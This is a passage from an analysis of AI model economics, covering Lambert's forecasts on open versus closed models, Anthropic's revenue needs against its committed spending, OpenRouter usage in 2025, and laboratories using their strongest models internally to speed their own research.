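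Lambert thinks closed models will also keep an advantage because one company designs the model, the software around it and the system that runs it. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he suggests that closed laboratories could add to this advantage by training their models directly on users' feedback. He expects Anthropic, OpenAI and perhaps Google to form an oligopoly like the one in cloud computing, with high margins that would pay for training.

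A user paying $2,000 a month brings in $24,000 a year. Anthropic would need about 4.5 million such users to cover the average of $108 billion a year that it has committed to spend through the end of 2030. That is a lot of people to find at that price, although a company might gladly pay it for an employee who costs many times as much.

Evidence from 2025 supports Lambert only in part. Programmers used more capable models than any other group on OpenRouter, but usually not the best available. When Grok Code Fast 1 appeared, it took first place in programming from Anthropic's models, mainly because it was cheap or free. But use of Claude 4 Sonnet continued on its earlier trend, so the people who already paid for a strong model seem to have stayed with it. Many users of coding agents pay by subscription, and this data doesn't include their choices.

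Lambert thinks open models will take over much repetitive, automated work, where a business finds a model that does the job and keeps it because switching is expensive. He expects the open market to become larger than the closed one, with its profits spread over many companies. His view is therefore compatible with models overshooting what most uses need, as long as enough customers still buy the most capable models to fund the next one. He also warns that investors are subsidising tokens and that some companies are forcing agents on employees who get little use from them, so current sales may overstate what people would pay.

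### The laboratories as their own customers

Laboratories also use their strongest models to develop the next ones. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's S-1 calls this "closing the loop", makes it the core of the company's business plan, and warns that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

An AI laboratory can have good reason to use a model of its own that is too expensive for its customers. It pays only the cost of running the model, not the list price, and it can apply a small improvement to a very large budget. If a laboratory spends $10 billion a year on research computing, a model that helps it use that computing 5% more efficiently is worth up to $500 million a year, compared with up to $500,000 for a company that spends $10 million. Laboratories may therefore keep wanting more capability long after most other buyers are satisfied.

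This kind of demand doesn't pay for training by itself, because it brings in no outside money. A better research model pays off only if it lowers the laboratory's costs or leads to something customers will buy. A model that never goes on sale could still earn back its cost, but only if the models it helped to build sell well enough. Running a research model also uses chips that could be serving customers.

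A laboratory has little time to profit from a new model if rivals match it within three or four months, but it could charge a premium for longer if AI speeds up research enough to extend that lead. Lambert thinks claims that this will give the closed laboratories an unassailable advantage are overblown. He also expects them to release their best models through APIs later than they do now, partly to prevent distillation and partly to save scarce computing power for more profitable uses. Outside developers would then have fewer models to choose from, so a low share of frontier models in their purchases would be weaker evidence of low demand.
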